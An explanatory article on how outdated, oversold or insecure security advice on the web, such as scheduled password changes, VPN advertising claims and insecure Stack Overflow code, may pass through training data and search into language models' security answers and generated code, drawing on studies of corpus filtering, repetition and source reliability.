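# How low-quality web security advice shapes the security guidance language models give

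## What is security guidance from a language model, and how does web text reach it?

A language model is a program that learns to predict how text tends to continue by training on a very large amount of it. Companies then train these models further to answer questions and write software, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. People ask the chatbots about passwords, scams and hacked accounts, and programmers use them to write code that other people's accounts will depend on. Much of the training text comes from the web, where some security advice is sound and some is outdated, wrong or written to sell something. Researchers have begun to ask how much of the bad advice carries over into the models' answers and code.

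People ask chatbots about security. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched the 1.6 million English conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges, and found 14,727 prompts about security or privacy. Some users wanted advice and others wanted code.

### Two requests, both about security

"What makes for a secure password?" is one of 900 questions that Prakash, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Learned, Lagged, LLM-splained*, put to OpenAI's GPT. The model recommended a mix of capitals, small letters, numbers and symbols, and regular changes. The US standards agency has dropped both ideas. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) forbid websites to demand a mix of character types, or to demand a new password unless there is evidence that someone has compromised the old one. They ask instead for at least 15 characters where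 a password is the only protection, and for a check against a list of common and stolen passwords. (The rules bind the sites, not the people choosing passwords. Adding a symbol does no harm, but it is no longer what good advice leads with.)

In *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked five AI coding assistants for a small web application with a sign-up page, a login page and a members-only page. In the plainest version of the request, they asked for something "production-ready" and did not mention security. The assistant returns files that the programmer can run. It answers security questions the programmer never asked through what it includes or leaves out, such as how short a password may be, whether the database stores the password itself or only a scrambled form of it (a hash), how many wrong guesses the login page allows, and when a session expires.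 Singh and colleagues found that code from such requests consistently lacked important protections, above all against repeated guessing. They barred a common software layer that makes database queries safer, which made the test harsher than ordinary use in that respect but does not affect the limit on guesses.

Both replies are security guidance. A user can read the password advice and compare it with another source, but the reply to the coding request contains security decisions that go unnoticed unless someone reads the code and knows what it should include.

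### From web page to answer

Most developers say little about their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the models were made. The numbers below apply only to Olmo 3, because other companies' recipes differ in ways outsiders cannot check.

**Crawling.** The web text comes from Common Crawl, an archive of pages copied by automated programs. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion documents, none collected after December 2024. Such a crawl brings in official guidance, forum threads, old tutorials and *SEO-driven content* (from "search engine optimisation"), meaning pages written mainly to rank in search engines, usually to earn advertising revenue or sell a product. It also misses some up-to-date security research, which Prakash and colleagues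 point out is often behind paywalls, while marketing is free to read.

**Filtering.** Simple rules then removed spam sites, very short and very long pages, repetitive text and anything not in English, which cut the collection by about 85%. Removing duplicates brought it down to 9.7 billion documents. Where several pages were nearly identical, the most recently crawled copy stayed, which should help a little to remove outdated versions. But deduplication only catches copied wording, so a thousand articles that make the same bad recommendation in different words can all survive it.

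Next came a *quality filter*, a rule or classifier that developers use to decide which documents enter the training corpus. Ettinger and colleagues trained theirs to favour pages that resemble certain collections of explanations and chatbot conversations over ordinary web text. A high score therefore means roughly that a page reads like a helpful answer. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) states that "quality" in this line of work is a classifier's prediction of how useful a page will be for training, rather than a property of the page itself. None of the web filters that Ettinger and colleagues list tests whether a page's claims are true, so a clear, well-organised article in favour of changing passwords every 90 days could plausibly score well.

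**Pretraining** is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across the whole corpus. Web pages made up 76% of the Olmo 3 pretraining mix, and code from GitHub made up about 7%. Filtering also gave the best-scoring pages extra weight, because the developers repeated them up to seven times. From this mix, the model learns general tendencies about what text is likely to come next, and it can blend a current standard with an old tutorial. Developers call the result a *base model*. It continues the text it is given, so if someone types a question about passwords, it may continue with an answer or with more questions in the style of a help page.

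Before finishing the base model, Ettinger and colleagues trained it on a further 100 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one) of selected and partly machine-written text. Nearly 6% of those tokens came from Reddit posts that software had turned into questions and answers. The same web text can therefore enter training twice, the second time rewritten as an answer.

**Post-training** is all the later training that turns the base model into an assistant. It uses worked examples of good replies, pairs of better and worse replies, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that score well. Developers can use it to replace a bad habit with a good one. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) reports that some vendors have people rate the security of generated code. But post-training could also teach a common mistake again, and in a more assured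 tone, if the raters share the mistake or if another model made it when writing the worked examples.

Many chatbots now search the web before replying. Kim and colleagues tested three commercial models at their default settings, which included search. With search, a page can shape an answer on the day it appears, without the model being trained on it. The search may return the current standard or a poor article that ranks well. On its project page, *When AI gives advice, correct is not enough*, a New York University team asks developers to build models that can tell evidence from SEO content, forums and product marketing.

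NIST published the final text of its current password rules in July 2025, seven months after the Olmo 3 crawl ended, so no filter could have found that text in the crawl. A model trained on the crawl could get it only from later training data or a live search.

### Kinds of error

"Wrong" covers several different faults in security guidance, and they probably have different origins.

| Kind of error | What it means | Example |
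|---|---|---|
| False | The evidence contradicts it, and it was never right | "https" and a lock icon show that a website is legitimate |
| Stale | It was once official or sensible, and has since been withdrawn or overtaken | Change all your passwords on a regular schedule |
| Oversold | It credits a product or technique with protection it does not give | A VPN, which encrypts an internet connection, protects you from phishing |
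| Incomplete | It is right as far as it goes but omits something that matters | After a thief learns the master password of your password manager, change it (with no word about the passwords stored inside) |
| Badly prioritised | The urgent step is there, but buried | Twelve general safety tips for someone whose email account has just been hijacked, with account recovery last |
| Insecure code | The program works but leaves a flaw that an attacker can use | A login page that allows unlimited guesses |

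The examples of false, stale, oversold and incomplete advice are based on answers that Prakash and colleagues collected. The hijacked account example is invented, but the NYU team complains of long generic checklists like the one it describes. Researchers call a widespread false or stale belief about security a *security misconception*. The belief about the lock icon is an example. HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website, but a fraudster's website can use it too.

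Distinguishing false advice from stale advice is useful even when both would harm the user equally, because a researcher can trace stale advice to the years and pages in which it was normal. A false statement may have no such history, because models also invent things. Bad prioritising is the hardest of these to measure, since it depends on who is asking. Kim and colleagues, for instance, score answers against a checklist of points that a correct reply should cover, and a reply can earn credit for a point no matter where in the reply that point appears.

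### Working code and secure code

Code is *functionally correct* when it does what was asked, which programmers usually judge by running tests. That code can still be dangerous, so security correctness is a separate property. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) defines it by whether secrets stay secret, data stays intact and the service stays up during an attack.

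Morkonda and colleagues asked several models to write the part of a website that takes a picture's name and returns that picture from a folder. Google's Gemini wrote code that opens whatever file the visitor names, while IBM's watsonx used a ready-made function that only opens files inside the folder. Both versions work the same with ordinary picture names, but a visitor could read other files on the machine by giving Gemini's version a carefully chosen name.

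That software flaw is a *vulnerability* because an attacker can use it. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* distinguishes this from a *weakness*, the underlying condition that can lead to a vulnerability. MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration, or *CWE*, the standard public list of numbered types of flaw. Escaping from a folder in this way is CWE-22, "path traversal". A CWE number identifies a type of flaw, while a particular known flaw in a particular product gets a CVE number, as OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains.

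To find such flaws in thousands of programs, researchers often use *static analysis*, in which software searches the code for dangerous patterns without running it. This takes little effort, but it misses many flaws and can raise false alarms. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test in which a static tool found the expected weakness in 18% of samples, while people reading the same code found it in 74%. Researchers can instead run the program and attack it, as Santos de Moura and colleagues did for 119 small tasks. They gave every program one test of whether it worked and another of whether it withstood an attack. Among the newest flagship models in their study, the share of programs that worked but failed the attack test ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

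Many studies summarize such results as a *security pass rate*, the share of tasks in which the code avoids the flaw under test. Studies define this rate differently, so a rate from static analysis should not be ranked against one from live attacks. *False Security Confidence in Benign LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses the term "false security confidence" for people's unwarranted trust in code because it works.

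### Three claims that need different evidence

Evidence that language models make security errors does not show that the same errors appear on the web. Even if they do, showing that web text caused the models' errors requires further evidence.

**Models make security errors.** To show this, a study needs to make realistic requests and check the replies. It should check advice against an *authoritative source*, meaning the relevant standard, official documentation or research, and check code with a security test. It should also ask each question more than once. Kim and colleagues asked each model every question ten times, and two highly rated replies from Claude disagreed about what HTTPS guarantees. The results apply only to the models and search settings tested, and models change quickly.

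**The errors resemble common errors on the web.** To test this, a researcher would have to sample the pages people find, score them by the same standard as the model's replies, and check whether the mistakes common on those pages are also common in the replies, and the rare ones also rare. Finding individual matches is not enough, because the web is so large that almost any wrong statement appears somewhere on it. Prakash and colleagues' impression that some replies sounded like product websites is a useful lead, but it is not a count.

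**Web content caused the errors.** The cleanest evidence would come from training two models that differ only in whether the suspect pages were in the corpus, and then comparing their answers. Without that, researchers have to rule out other causes, and there are several. One is the request itself. In a task from Santos de Moura and colleagues, the program had to read a file in a format called YAML, and the starting code supplied to the model already loaded an unsafe tool for the purpose. About 80% of the working Python programs were insecure. In JavaScript, where the usual tool is safe by default, none were. The models largely used what lay in front of them. (Old tutorials may be part of the reason they saw nothing wrong with it. The experiment cannot tell.)

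Shared errors are similarly ambiguous. Nearly every model in that study failed to remove line breaks from text before writing it to a log, which lets an attacker forge log entries. The models may have learned this from the same careless examples, or they may have just followed the task's instructions, which didn't mention security.

Researchers sometimes attribute a model's errors to its training data without testing the link. Morkonda and colleagues state that unvetted training code causes vulnerabilities in generated code, but their experiment measures only how often the vulnerabilities occur. Prakash and colleagues suspect an excess of marketing text in the training data, but say they cannot confirm it because the companies do not disclose that data. Researchers can search an open corpus, such as Olmo 3's, for the suspect pages. Finding them would show that the model could have learned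 the error there, but not that it would have answered differently without them.

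## How good is the security advice on the web?

Most security advice on the web is sound, according to experts who rated a large sample of it. *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web* (Redmiles, Warford and colleagues, 2020) collected 374 different pieces of advice and asked security experts how following each one would affect an ordinary person. The experts thought that 89% would make that person safer. This is evidence against the broad claim that models give bad security advice because the web contains little else. A narrower claim could still hold, because some of the advice the experts approved was out of date and the sample left out most of the marketing.

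### What the experts approved

To see what the public would find, Redmiles and colleagues had 50 people write search queries about security and collected the top 20 Google results for each query in September 2017. They added articles from websites that security researchers, university IT staff and librarians recommended. Hired readers removed off-topic pages, which left 1,264 documents. Two of the researchers read these and found 2,780 instructions to ordinary users, covering 374 distinct behaviours, such as using a password manager or covering a laptop's camera.

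The raters were 41 security professionals, only three of them academics. Three raters judged whether each behaviour would help a typical user, make no difference or do harm. Redmiles and colleagues reported in their conference slides that 333 behaviours passed. The experts considered the other 41 (11%) useless or harmful, or disagreed about them. One behaviour they considered useless was changing your username regularly.

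The experts failed to prioritise, placing 118 of the behaviours among the five things a user should do first. The public did no better, placing 146 in their top three. When Redmiles and colleagues combined the expert votes into a single ranking, unique passwords came first and updates second, which few would dispute. But two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof besides the password, came 25th, while "Remember your passwords" is ninth in the University of Maryland's *Priority Ranking of Advice by Experts (Computed with Matrix Factorization)*. The US government alone offered 205 different pieces of advice. Readers could hardly work out the priorities for themselves, because none of the advice made clear which threat it protected against, as Redmiles remarked in The Daily Swig's *Online security advice fails to help users prioritize problems, says report*.

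The 89% measures expert opinion, which was sometimes out of date. One of the 374 behaviours was to leave a password unchanged unless someone has compromised it. All three raters called this harmful, and their median estimate was that it would raise a user's risk by 30%. NIST had adopted the same advice two years earlier. A majority of raters also approved of telling people not to let browsers remember passwords, which Redmiles and colleagues also count as outdated. The raters estimated that using a browser's incognito mode would cut risk by 45%, compared with 5% for encrypting a hard drive, although incognito mode mainly stops the browser from keeping a record on the user's own machine. These estimates are rough because each item had only three raters.

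The figure also leaves out much of what a web crawl collects. Redmiles and colleagues first removed 229 documents that advertised security or privacy products and 421 that contained nothing a reader could act on, such as news reports, which left 614. They rated the instructions in those documents without the surrounding explanations, so an instruction to use a VPN could pass even if the page was wrong about what a VPN does. They also counted a behaviour that appeared on one page as much as one that appeared on a hundred, although repetition presumably has a large effect on what a model learns from the pages.

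This kind of rating doesn't capture omissions. Neil (2025), in *Understanding Root Causes for Online Cybersecurity Advice Challenges*, checked what web services tell customers whose accounts have been hacked. About 85% of the services offered no such advice. Of those that did, only 39% covered all five stages of recovery, from noticing the break-in to preventing another. Nearly nine in ten recommended a strong password, but fewer than half explained how to limit the intruder's access.

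A model that faithfully reproduced the web's consumer security advice would therefore make mostly reasonable recommendations, but too many of them and in no useful order. It would also repeat a few beliefs that experts were slow to drop.

### How the advice gets written

For *Who Comes Up with this Stuff?*, Neil, Sri Ramulu and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 people who write security advice for the general public, employees or students. Twelve were freelancers, six worked for universities and three for companies.

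Twenty of the 21 writers interviewed drew on outside sources, mostly standards, regulations and government pages. This probably helps explain why so much of the advice was sound, since Neil and colleagues judged most of the sources authoritative. But the writers had few sources in common. Of the 20 they named, only five came up in six or more interviews. Ten writers used the international ISO standards and nine used NIST's publications.

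Most changes were responses to news. Thirteen writers chose topics based on incidents or current trends, and 16 updated their advice after an event. Few deliberately removed advice, so it tends to accumulate on their pages. Four said they would drop or play down advice about obsolete technology, and most had little to say when the interviewers asked what they left out. One university writer said somebody ought to be checking that old pages are still relevant, and "that's an area that we're not really that good at."

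Neil and colleagues had suspected that lawyers might be partly responsible for the wide range of advice, because an organisation that warns about everything is harder to blame. A third of the writers said the legal department was routinely involved, and another third said it sometimes was. The researchers concluded that legal involvement could not account for the range.

Journalists also publish security advice. Quinlan, Ceross and Simpson (2023), in *The efficacy potential of cyber security advice as presented in news articles*, started from 15,422 British and North American articles and found that security advice in the news had increased sharply since 2018. They thought many of the articles were too short and too hard to read to be of much use. Redmiles and colleagues had tested comprehension with real readers and found general news among the easier sources, so the two studies disagree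 on readability, though not on the volume of advice.

The interviews cover writers who meant to inform readers, and old advice tends to accumulate even in their work. The interviews don't cover people who write pages to earn commission on sales.

### How two password rules went stale

Password rules show how long old advice can last. NIST's *Strength of Passwords* explains that online services introduced composition rules, which require a mix of character types, because people choose easily guessed passwords when given a free choice. The rule that passwords must be changed regularly is older. According to CERIAS's *New Myths for Old* (2026), a blog post from Purdue University's security research centre, the belief in monthly changes had lasted about thirty years by 2006. The reasoning was that a stolen password would soon stop working. Redmiles and colleagues cite a 2004 NIST guideline as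 an example of the old advice.

Both rules relied on people choosing something new and hard to guess, but people mostly made the smallest change that the website would accept. Someone who wanted "password" would type "Password1". In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) tested how much this habit weakened forced changes, using old passwords from more than 7,700 expired university accounts. Their program tried likely alterations to a person's earlier password. For 17% of the accounts, it found the next password in fewer than five guesses, few enough to try on a live login page. With a stolen file of scrambled passwords to test against, it broke 41% within about three seconds each. A thief who had the old password could therefore often work out the new one, so forced changes protected accounts much less than people assumed. CERIAS adds that the policy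 pushed people towards weak, memorable passwords that they reused elsewhere.

NIST (2017) withdrew its support for both rules in June of that year, and hardened the wording in the revision of July 2025:

| Practice | June 2017 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Demanding a mix of character types | Websites "SHOULD NOT impose other composition rules" | Websites "SHALL NOT impose other composition rules" |
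| Demanding regular changes | Websites "SHOULD NOT require" them | Websites "SHALL NOT require" them |
| Demanding a change after evidence of compromise | Required | Required |

NIST defines "SHOULD NOT" as discouraging a practice without prohibiting it, and "SHALL NOT" as a requirement that permits no deviation. In 2018, a website that forced monthly password changes was going against NIST's recommendation but could still claim to conform to the standard, a claim it could not make under the current text.

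Advice to change passwords regularly has been out of date since 2017, more than seven years before the Olmo 3 crawl ended. NIST also published drafts of its new revision in December 2022 and August 2024. A model trained on that crawl could easily have learned the newer position, so the final text's publication in 2025 is a weak explanation for a chatbot still recommending scheduled changes.

People were also slow to catch up. The experts who called it harmful to keep a sound password unchanged gave their ratings in mid-2019, and Redmiles and colleagues expected delays among experts to cause even longer delays among the public. Some commercial pages are up to date, however. Netwrix, which sells security software, correctly reports in *NIST password guidelines* that the current revision rules out both practices.

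### What VPN advertising promises

Companies with something to sell also write some of the clearest advice. Redmiles and colleagues asked members of the public to fill in words missing from the documents, and found that they understood pages from security companies and computer-repair firms better than most. Pages from the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Tactical Tech, two non-profits that together supplied 21% of the documents, were harder to follow. The researchers suggest that a firm with lay customers has to be readable to stay in business. Clear writing is therefore a poor guide to whether the writer is selling something.

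VPNs are the best-studied case of how selling a product affects the security advice about it. A VPN can hide a user's traffic from the owner of a café's wifi, and the user's network address from the websites they visit. In *Investigating Influencer VPN Ads on YouTube* (2022), Akgul, Roberts and colleagues studied the VPN advertisements that YouTube presenters read out in their own videos. They started from a random 1.4% of all YouTube videos, searched the English subtitles of the more popular ones for "VPN", and analysed 243 videos that contained such advertisements. Those videos had 63 million views, which would scale up to about 4.4 billion across the whole site.

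In 154 of the 243 videos, the presenter described the protection in absolute terms, for example by saying that the user would be completely anonymous. Only 26 made the more realistic claim that a VPN helps. Twenty-five promised protection against almost everything. One presenter told viewers that with NordVPN "you won't ever have to worry about anything on the internet again."

Some of the narrower claims mislead more subtly. Twenty-one videos advertised protection against the theft of passwords and other login details, and 18 advertised it for bank cards and other financial information. But nearly all banks and login pages already encrypt their traffic with HTTPS, so a VPN usually adds little protection. Attacks on HTTPS do exist, but Akgul and colleagues object that the advertisements imply this information is easy to steal from anyone without a VPN. Chatbots have made similar claims for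 VPNs, as in the earlier phishing example.

Some of the exaggeration starts with the presenters rather than the seller. Akgul and colleagues asked 14 VPN companies for the instructions they give presenters, and only Surfshark supplied a full set, with about 30 talking points. Most presenters followed these loosely, but some promised more than the material did or made the risk of going without a VPN sound greater. One company's material is not enough to show how typical this is.

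These advertisements are spoken, so counting them doesn't show how many web pages make the same claims. But they show which false claims the industry has a reason to repeat, and a researcher could look for those claims in written marketing.

### Code that programmers copy

Security advice for programmers looks worse, and the evidence is stronger because it comes from an experiment. In *You Get Where You're Looking For*, Acar, Backes and colleagues (2016) gave 54 Android developers short programming tasks with security consequences, such as storing data safely or making an encrypted connection. One group could look for help only on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, often with code to copy. The second group could use only Google's official Android documentation, the third only books, and the fourth whatever it liked.

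The Stack Overflow group wrote significantly less secure code than the groups with official documentation or books. But under time pressure, it got more of its programs to work than the official documentation group did, so developers with a deadline have good reason to go back to Stack Overflow. Acar and colleagues also read the 139 Stack Overflow threads that participants had opened and found that only 17% contained secure code.

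Because the researchers decided who used which source, they could attribute the difference to the source itself rather than to the sort of developer who prefers it. The study was small, with 54 participants in four groups, and it tested people rather than models. It makes it plausible that a model trained on the same threads would pick up the same habits, but doesn't establish this, because a model also learns from official documentation and a great deal of other code.

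In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) looked for the effect in finished software. They gathered security-related code examples from Stack Overflow, trained a classifier to sort them into secure and insecure, and searched 1.3 million Android apps for matching code. They found matches in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those contained at least one insecure example. That is roughly 196,000 apps, or about 15% of all the apps searched. A match does not quite prove copying from Stack Overflow, since an app's developer and the person who posted the answer may both have taken the code from somewhere else.

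These results conflict less with the 89% for consumer advice than they seem to, because the web can give mostly good advice and still contain many bad code examples. Any panel of experts would approve of "use encryption", but a code example has to use a particular method and settings, and one bad setting can undo the protection while the program keeps working.

### Pages written to rank in search

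People often blame SEO-driven content for bad answers, but researchers have measured it mainly outside security. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann et al., 2024) tracked the results of Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year on 7,392 searches for product reviews. Only a small portion of the product reviews on the web used affiliate links, which earn the website a commission when a reader buys something, but most of the reviews that the search engines returned did. Pages that relied more heavily on these links also tended to have simpler text.

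Such pages could reach a model through its pretraining data or through search results. A pretraining crawl takes in a broad slice of the web, where these pages may be fairly rare. A chatbot that searches before it answers retrieves the top results, where they were common, at least for product reviews. How far this applies to security probably depends on the question. Sites can earn commission from a search for "best VPN", as with any other product search, but much less from someone who wants to recover a hijacked email account.

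No published study appears to have counted the SEO-driven pages among search results for security advice. The nearest figure comes from Redmiles and colleagues, who removed 229 advertisements, or 18% of their 1,264 documents. Not every advertisement is written to rank, though, and the count may miss SEO-driven pages that don't look like advertisements. The documents were also collected in 2017 and include sites that experts had recommended. Because the advertisements were removed before the rating began, the study cannot show whether their advice was any worse than the rest.

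## How does a claim repeated across the web become a model's default answer?

During pretraining, a language model learns to give each continuation the probability it has in the training text, whether or not it is true. The claim that most pages make in a given context therefore tends to become the model's usual answer there. Experiments broadly support this, although they used trivia, invented people and arithmetic rather than security advice. They also suggest that the truth has a modest advantage over scattered or absurd errors, but little or none over a plausible error that everyone makes in the same way.

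### The arithmetic of repetition

Take all the training passages that raise the question of when to change a password. Suppose that a share *p* of them make claim A, that people should change passwords on a schedule, and the rest make claim B, that they should do so only after a break-in. The model gives A a probability *q* and B the remaining 1 − *q*. For each passage, the model incurs a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually followed. The average penalty, called the loss, is

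L(*q*) = −*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*)

The slope of this curve is −*p*/*q* + (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is zero only at *q* = *p*. The curve bends upwards everywhere between 0 and 1, so this point is the minimum, and the model does best when *q* matches the share *p*.

With an invented share of *p* = 0.8 and natural logarithms, the loss works out as follows:

| Probability the model gives to claim A | Average loss |
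|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.93 |

A model that is nearly certain of claim A has almost twice the training loss of one whose probabilities match each claim's share of the passages, because it is penalised heavily on the one passage in five that makes claim B. A model that favours B, the better advice, has an even higher loss.

The way software turns a model's probabilities into words can also turn a majority on the web into near-unanimity in the model's answers. If the software samples, it repeats claim A, the old advice, about four times in five and gives the new advice the rest of the time. If it always picks the likeliest continuation, it repeats A every time, even if only 51% of the passages made that claim. Many systems use a setting called temperature to fall between these two. At half the normal temperature, A would appear about 94% of the time.

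The calculation assumes that each claim has one wording, which matters more than it may seem. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, points out that if correct answers make up half the text and the errors take many different forms, the correct answer will beat each single error even in a model that merely copies frequencies. The same arithmetic can favour a myth. If 40% of passages repeat one slogan and the other 60% divide evenly among three versions of the correct advice, the slogan is the likeliest single continuation. "Change your password every 90 days" is a slogan, while the advice that replaced it comes with conditions. (Models choose a piece of a word at a time, so real cases are less tidy.)

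Real models only approximate the minimum, and later training on human preferences changes the probabilities again. The calculation gives the starting point for that later training.

### How a model can hold both a myth and its correction

The share *p* depends on the context in which the claim appears. Suppose 1,000 passages discuss changing passwords, and 800 of them recommend a schedule. Ordinary articles account for 900 of the 1,000, and 765 of those (85%) recommend a schedule. The other 100 passages mention NIST by name, and only 35 of them recommend one. A model that has learned this difference will give the old advice a probability of 0.85 in an ordinary context and 0.35 when NIST is mentioned. If the software always picks the most likely answer, the model will recommend scheduled changes to a user who asks a general question and advise against them to a user who mentions NIST.

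The user's wording can have the same effect. "How often should I change my passwords?" implies a schedule, and pages that use the phrase probably tend to recommend one. A question about NIST's current rules resembles different pages. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes a broader version of this idea, in which models can group writers who share certain features into "personas" and use these to tell true statements from false ones, including in settings the training text did not cover.

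One wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the right one, and ordinary users may not get the right answer even when a carefully worded question produces it.

### Falsehoods learned by imitation

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is the classic test of whether models repeat popular errors. It contains 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief, on subjects including health, law and finance. The test was designed to find *imitative falsehoods*, false answers that a model gives because such answers are likely in its training text. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light.

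The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person who could use the internet. Larger models generally did worse. In one family, the largest model was 17 percentage points less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. This is expected because a larger model fits its training text more closely and so should reproduce common errors more faithfully.

Trick questions could have produced the same pattern. Lin and colleagues discarded questions that GPT-3 consistently got right, kept 437, and then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. The low scores therefore partly reflect how they chose the questions. To check whether odd phrasing was the cause, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these versions. Rewording the original questions barely changed the scores. These results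 make imitation the more likely explanation, but this is an inference, because Lin and colleagues did not count how often each false answer appeared in the training text.

The same GPT-3 model was truthful on 12.5% of questions with a prompt that encouraged falsehood, 20.4% with the standard prompt and 58.1% with one that encouraged helpful, truthful answers. But the share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18% with the standard prompt to 21% with the helpful one. Most of the improvement came from noncommittal replies such as "I have no comment", which the test counts as truthful, so the model often avoided the myth without giving the correct answer. The higher score therefore doesn't show that the model had known the right answers all along.

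These scores are old and do not show how current models would answer. Lin and colleagues later added results for four newer systems, up to early 2022, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences, and WebGPT, which could search the web. All four did better than the original GPT-3, and among the largest models truthfulness began to rise with size again, though slowly. WebGPT scored highest, but still well below humans. So larger models did not have to be less truthful once developers changed their training or gave them other help.

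### What junk text does to the rest

Poor text can harm a model even if it contains no false claims. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on invented biographies so that they could calculate how much each model had stored. In one experiment, an eighth of the text was useful, and each fact in it appeared 100 times during training. The rest was junk text consisting of biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, so few were repeated. Models trained on this mixture stored as little as a twentieth of the useful information stored by models trained without the junk, even though the useful facts appeared just as often. Much longer training recovered most of the loss.

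The junk data did no damage when it repeatedly described the same 1,000 people. If this carries over to the web, the large amount of text that appears only once could weaken a model's grasp of correct but uncommon advice, such as how to lock an intruder out of a hacked account. A myth repeated on thousands of pages would do little of this kind of harm, but the model would learn the myth too.

Allen-Zhu and Li also tried putting the same marker at the start of every useful passage, which cut the loss in stored knowledge from twentyfold to twofold. With 300 exposures to each fact, models trained with the marker stored as much as models trained without junk did at 100 exposures. The models learned to use the marker without being given its meaning, and Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that web addresses could work the same way, with a model learning to favor pages from wikipedia.org. But the useful biographies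 differed from the junk because they were repeated, not because they were true, so a website that kept repeating a false claim might benefit just as much.

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) found a different kind of harm in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, where they trained four finished models further on posts from Twitter/X. They mainly defined junk as short posts with more than 500 likes, reposts and replies, and compared it with long posts that had drawn no reaction. On difficult school science questions answered with step-by-step reasoning, one of the models, Llama 3 8B, scored 72.1% after training only on the comparison posts and 57.2% after training only on junk. Mixtures of the two produced scores in between. In most of the wrong answers, the model had skipped some or all of the reasoning. Further training on ordinary instructions helped, but the model remained 17 points below its original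 level.

Xing and colleagues also defined junk by content, as posts with superficial topics and attention-seeking language. Training on only such posts lowered the science score by about nine points, but the drop disappeared when a fifth of the posts were of better quality. Pretraining text is always a mixture, so the results for pure junk probably overstate the effect in pretraining. The study also measured reasoning, handling of long texts and safety, but not whether the models became more likely to state the posts' claims as fact. No follow-up appears to have tested that.

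### Do models learn which sources are reliable?

If models learned to give more weight to NIST than to forum posts, they could give correct advice even when most pages on a topic are wrong. This is hard to test on real pages because official guidance also differs from forum posts in style, length and subject.

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people meaningless aliases. They trained a model on statements about whom each alias stood for, along with questions and answers about the aliases. Each statement began with a random string of letters that served as its source. Statements from one source always agreed with the answers, while statements from another never did. The researchers then trained the model on statements about new aliases, without any answers to check them against.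 When asked about these aliases, the model relied more on statements from the source that had been right before.

The effect was small but statistically clear, and it grew with the size of the model, becoming noticeable at about 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). However, when Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with statements from a source it had not seen before than with those from the reliable source, a result they could not explain. Perhaps the model had learned to discount the unreliable source more than to favor the reliable one.

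On the web, a source's reputation is hard to separate from its style. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) wrote conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people in different styles and trained Llama 2 7B on them. If the model had no preference, it would have chosen each version 50% of the time. Instead, it favoured the newspaper version over the social media version in 60.7% of comparisons and over the novel-style version in 63.9%. It also favoured correct spelling over poor spelling.

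To find out why the model preferred newspaper style to that of novels, Li and colleagues then attached invented newspaper names to the facts. The model came to prefer whichever group of newspapers agreed with most of the other training text. They could also erase or reverse the preference for newspaper style by changing which style agreed with the majority.

Agreement with the majority is a sensible sign of reliability as long as the majority is right, but when advice changes, it favors the outdated advice. In June 2017, for example, NIST contradicted decades of password advice, so judging sources by agreement would have counted against it.

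Developers have tried to make sources more visible by adding each page's web address to the training text. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained this way on 60 billion tokens performed as well, on average across nine general tasks, as one trained normally on 100 billion. Adding broad quality scores gave no noticeable benefit, but *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that more finely graded scores helped. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that scrambled addresses worked as well as readable ones, which suggests that much of the benefit may come from showing the model which pages belong together rather than which sources to trust.

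The method also has a drawback that could matter for chatbots. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found, in experiments with small artificial languages, that models trained with such labels were worse at inferring what kind of text they were given when the prompt contained few clues. A one-line question about passwords that names no source probably contains few clues.

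Repetition can affect which source a model favors even when the prompt names the sources. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) describes tests in which a table from a government registry contradicted one from a social media user, and the user's table sometimes appeared twice. Telling Google's Gemma models to consider credibility and repetition reduced the influence of the repeated table, but not enough to restore their original ranking of the sources.

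### Does the truth have an advantage?

Frequency may matter less than all this implies, because true claims tend to fit together. For example, someone who knows that people respond to forced password changes by adding a digit can work out why scheduled changes achieve little. A stray error doesn't follow from other facts, so a model has to memorise it separately. Training might therefore favour correct claims even when they are no more common than false ones, and larger models might be better at using the connections between them.

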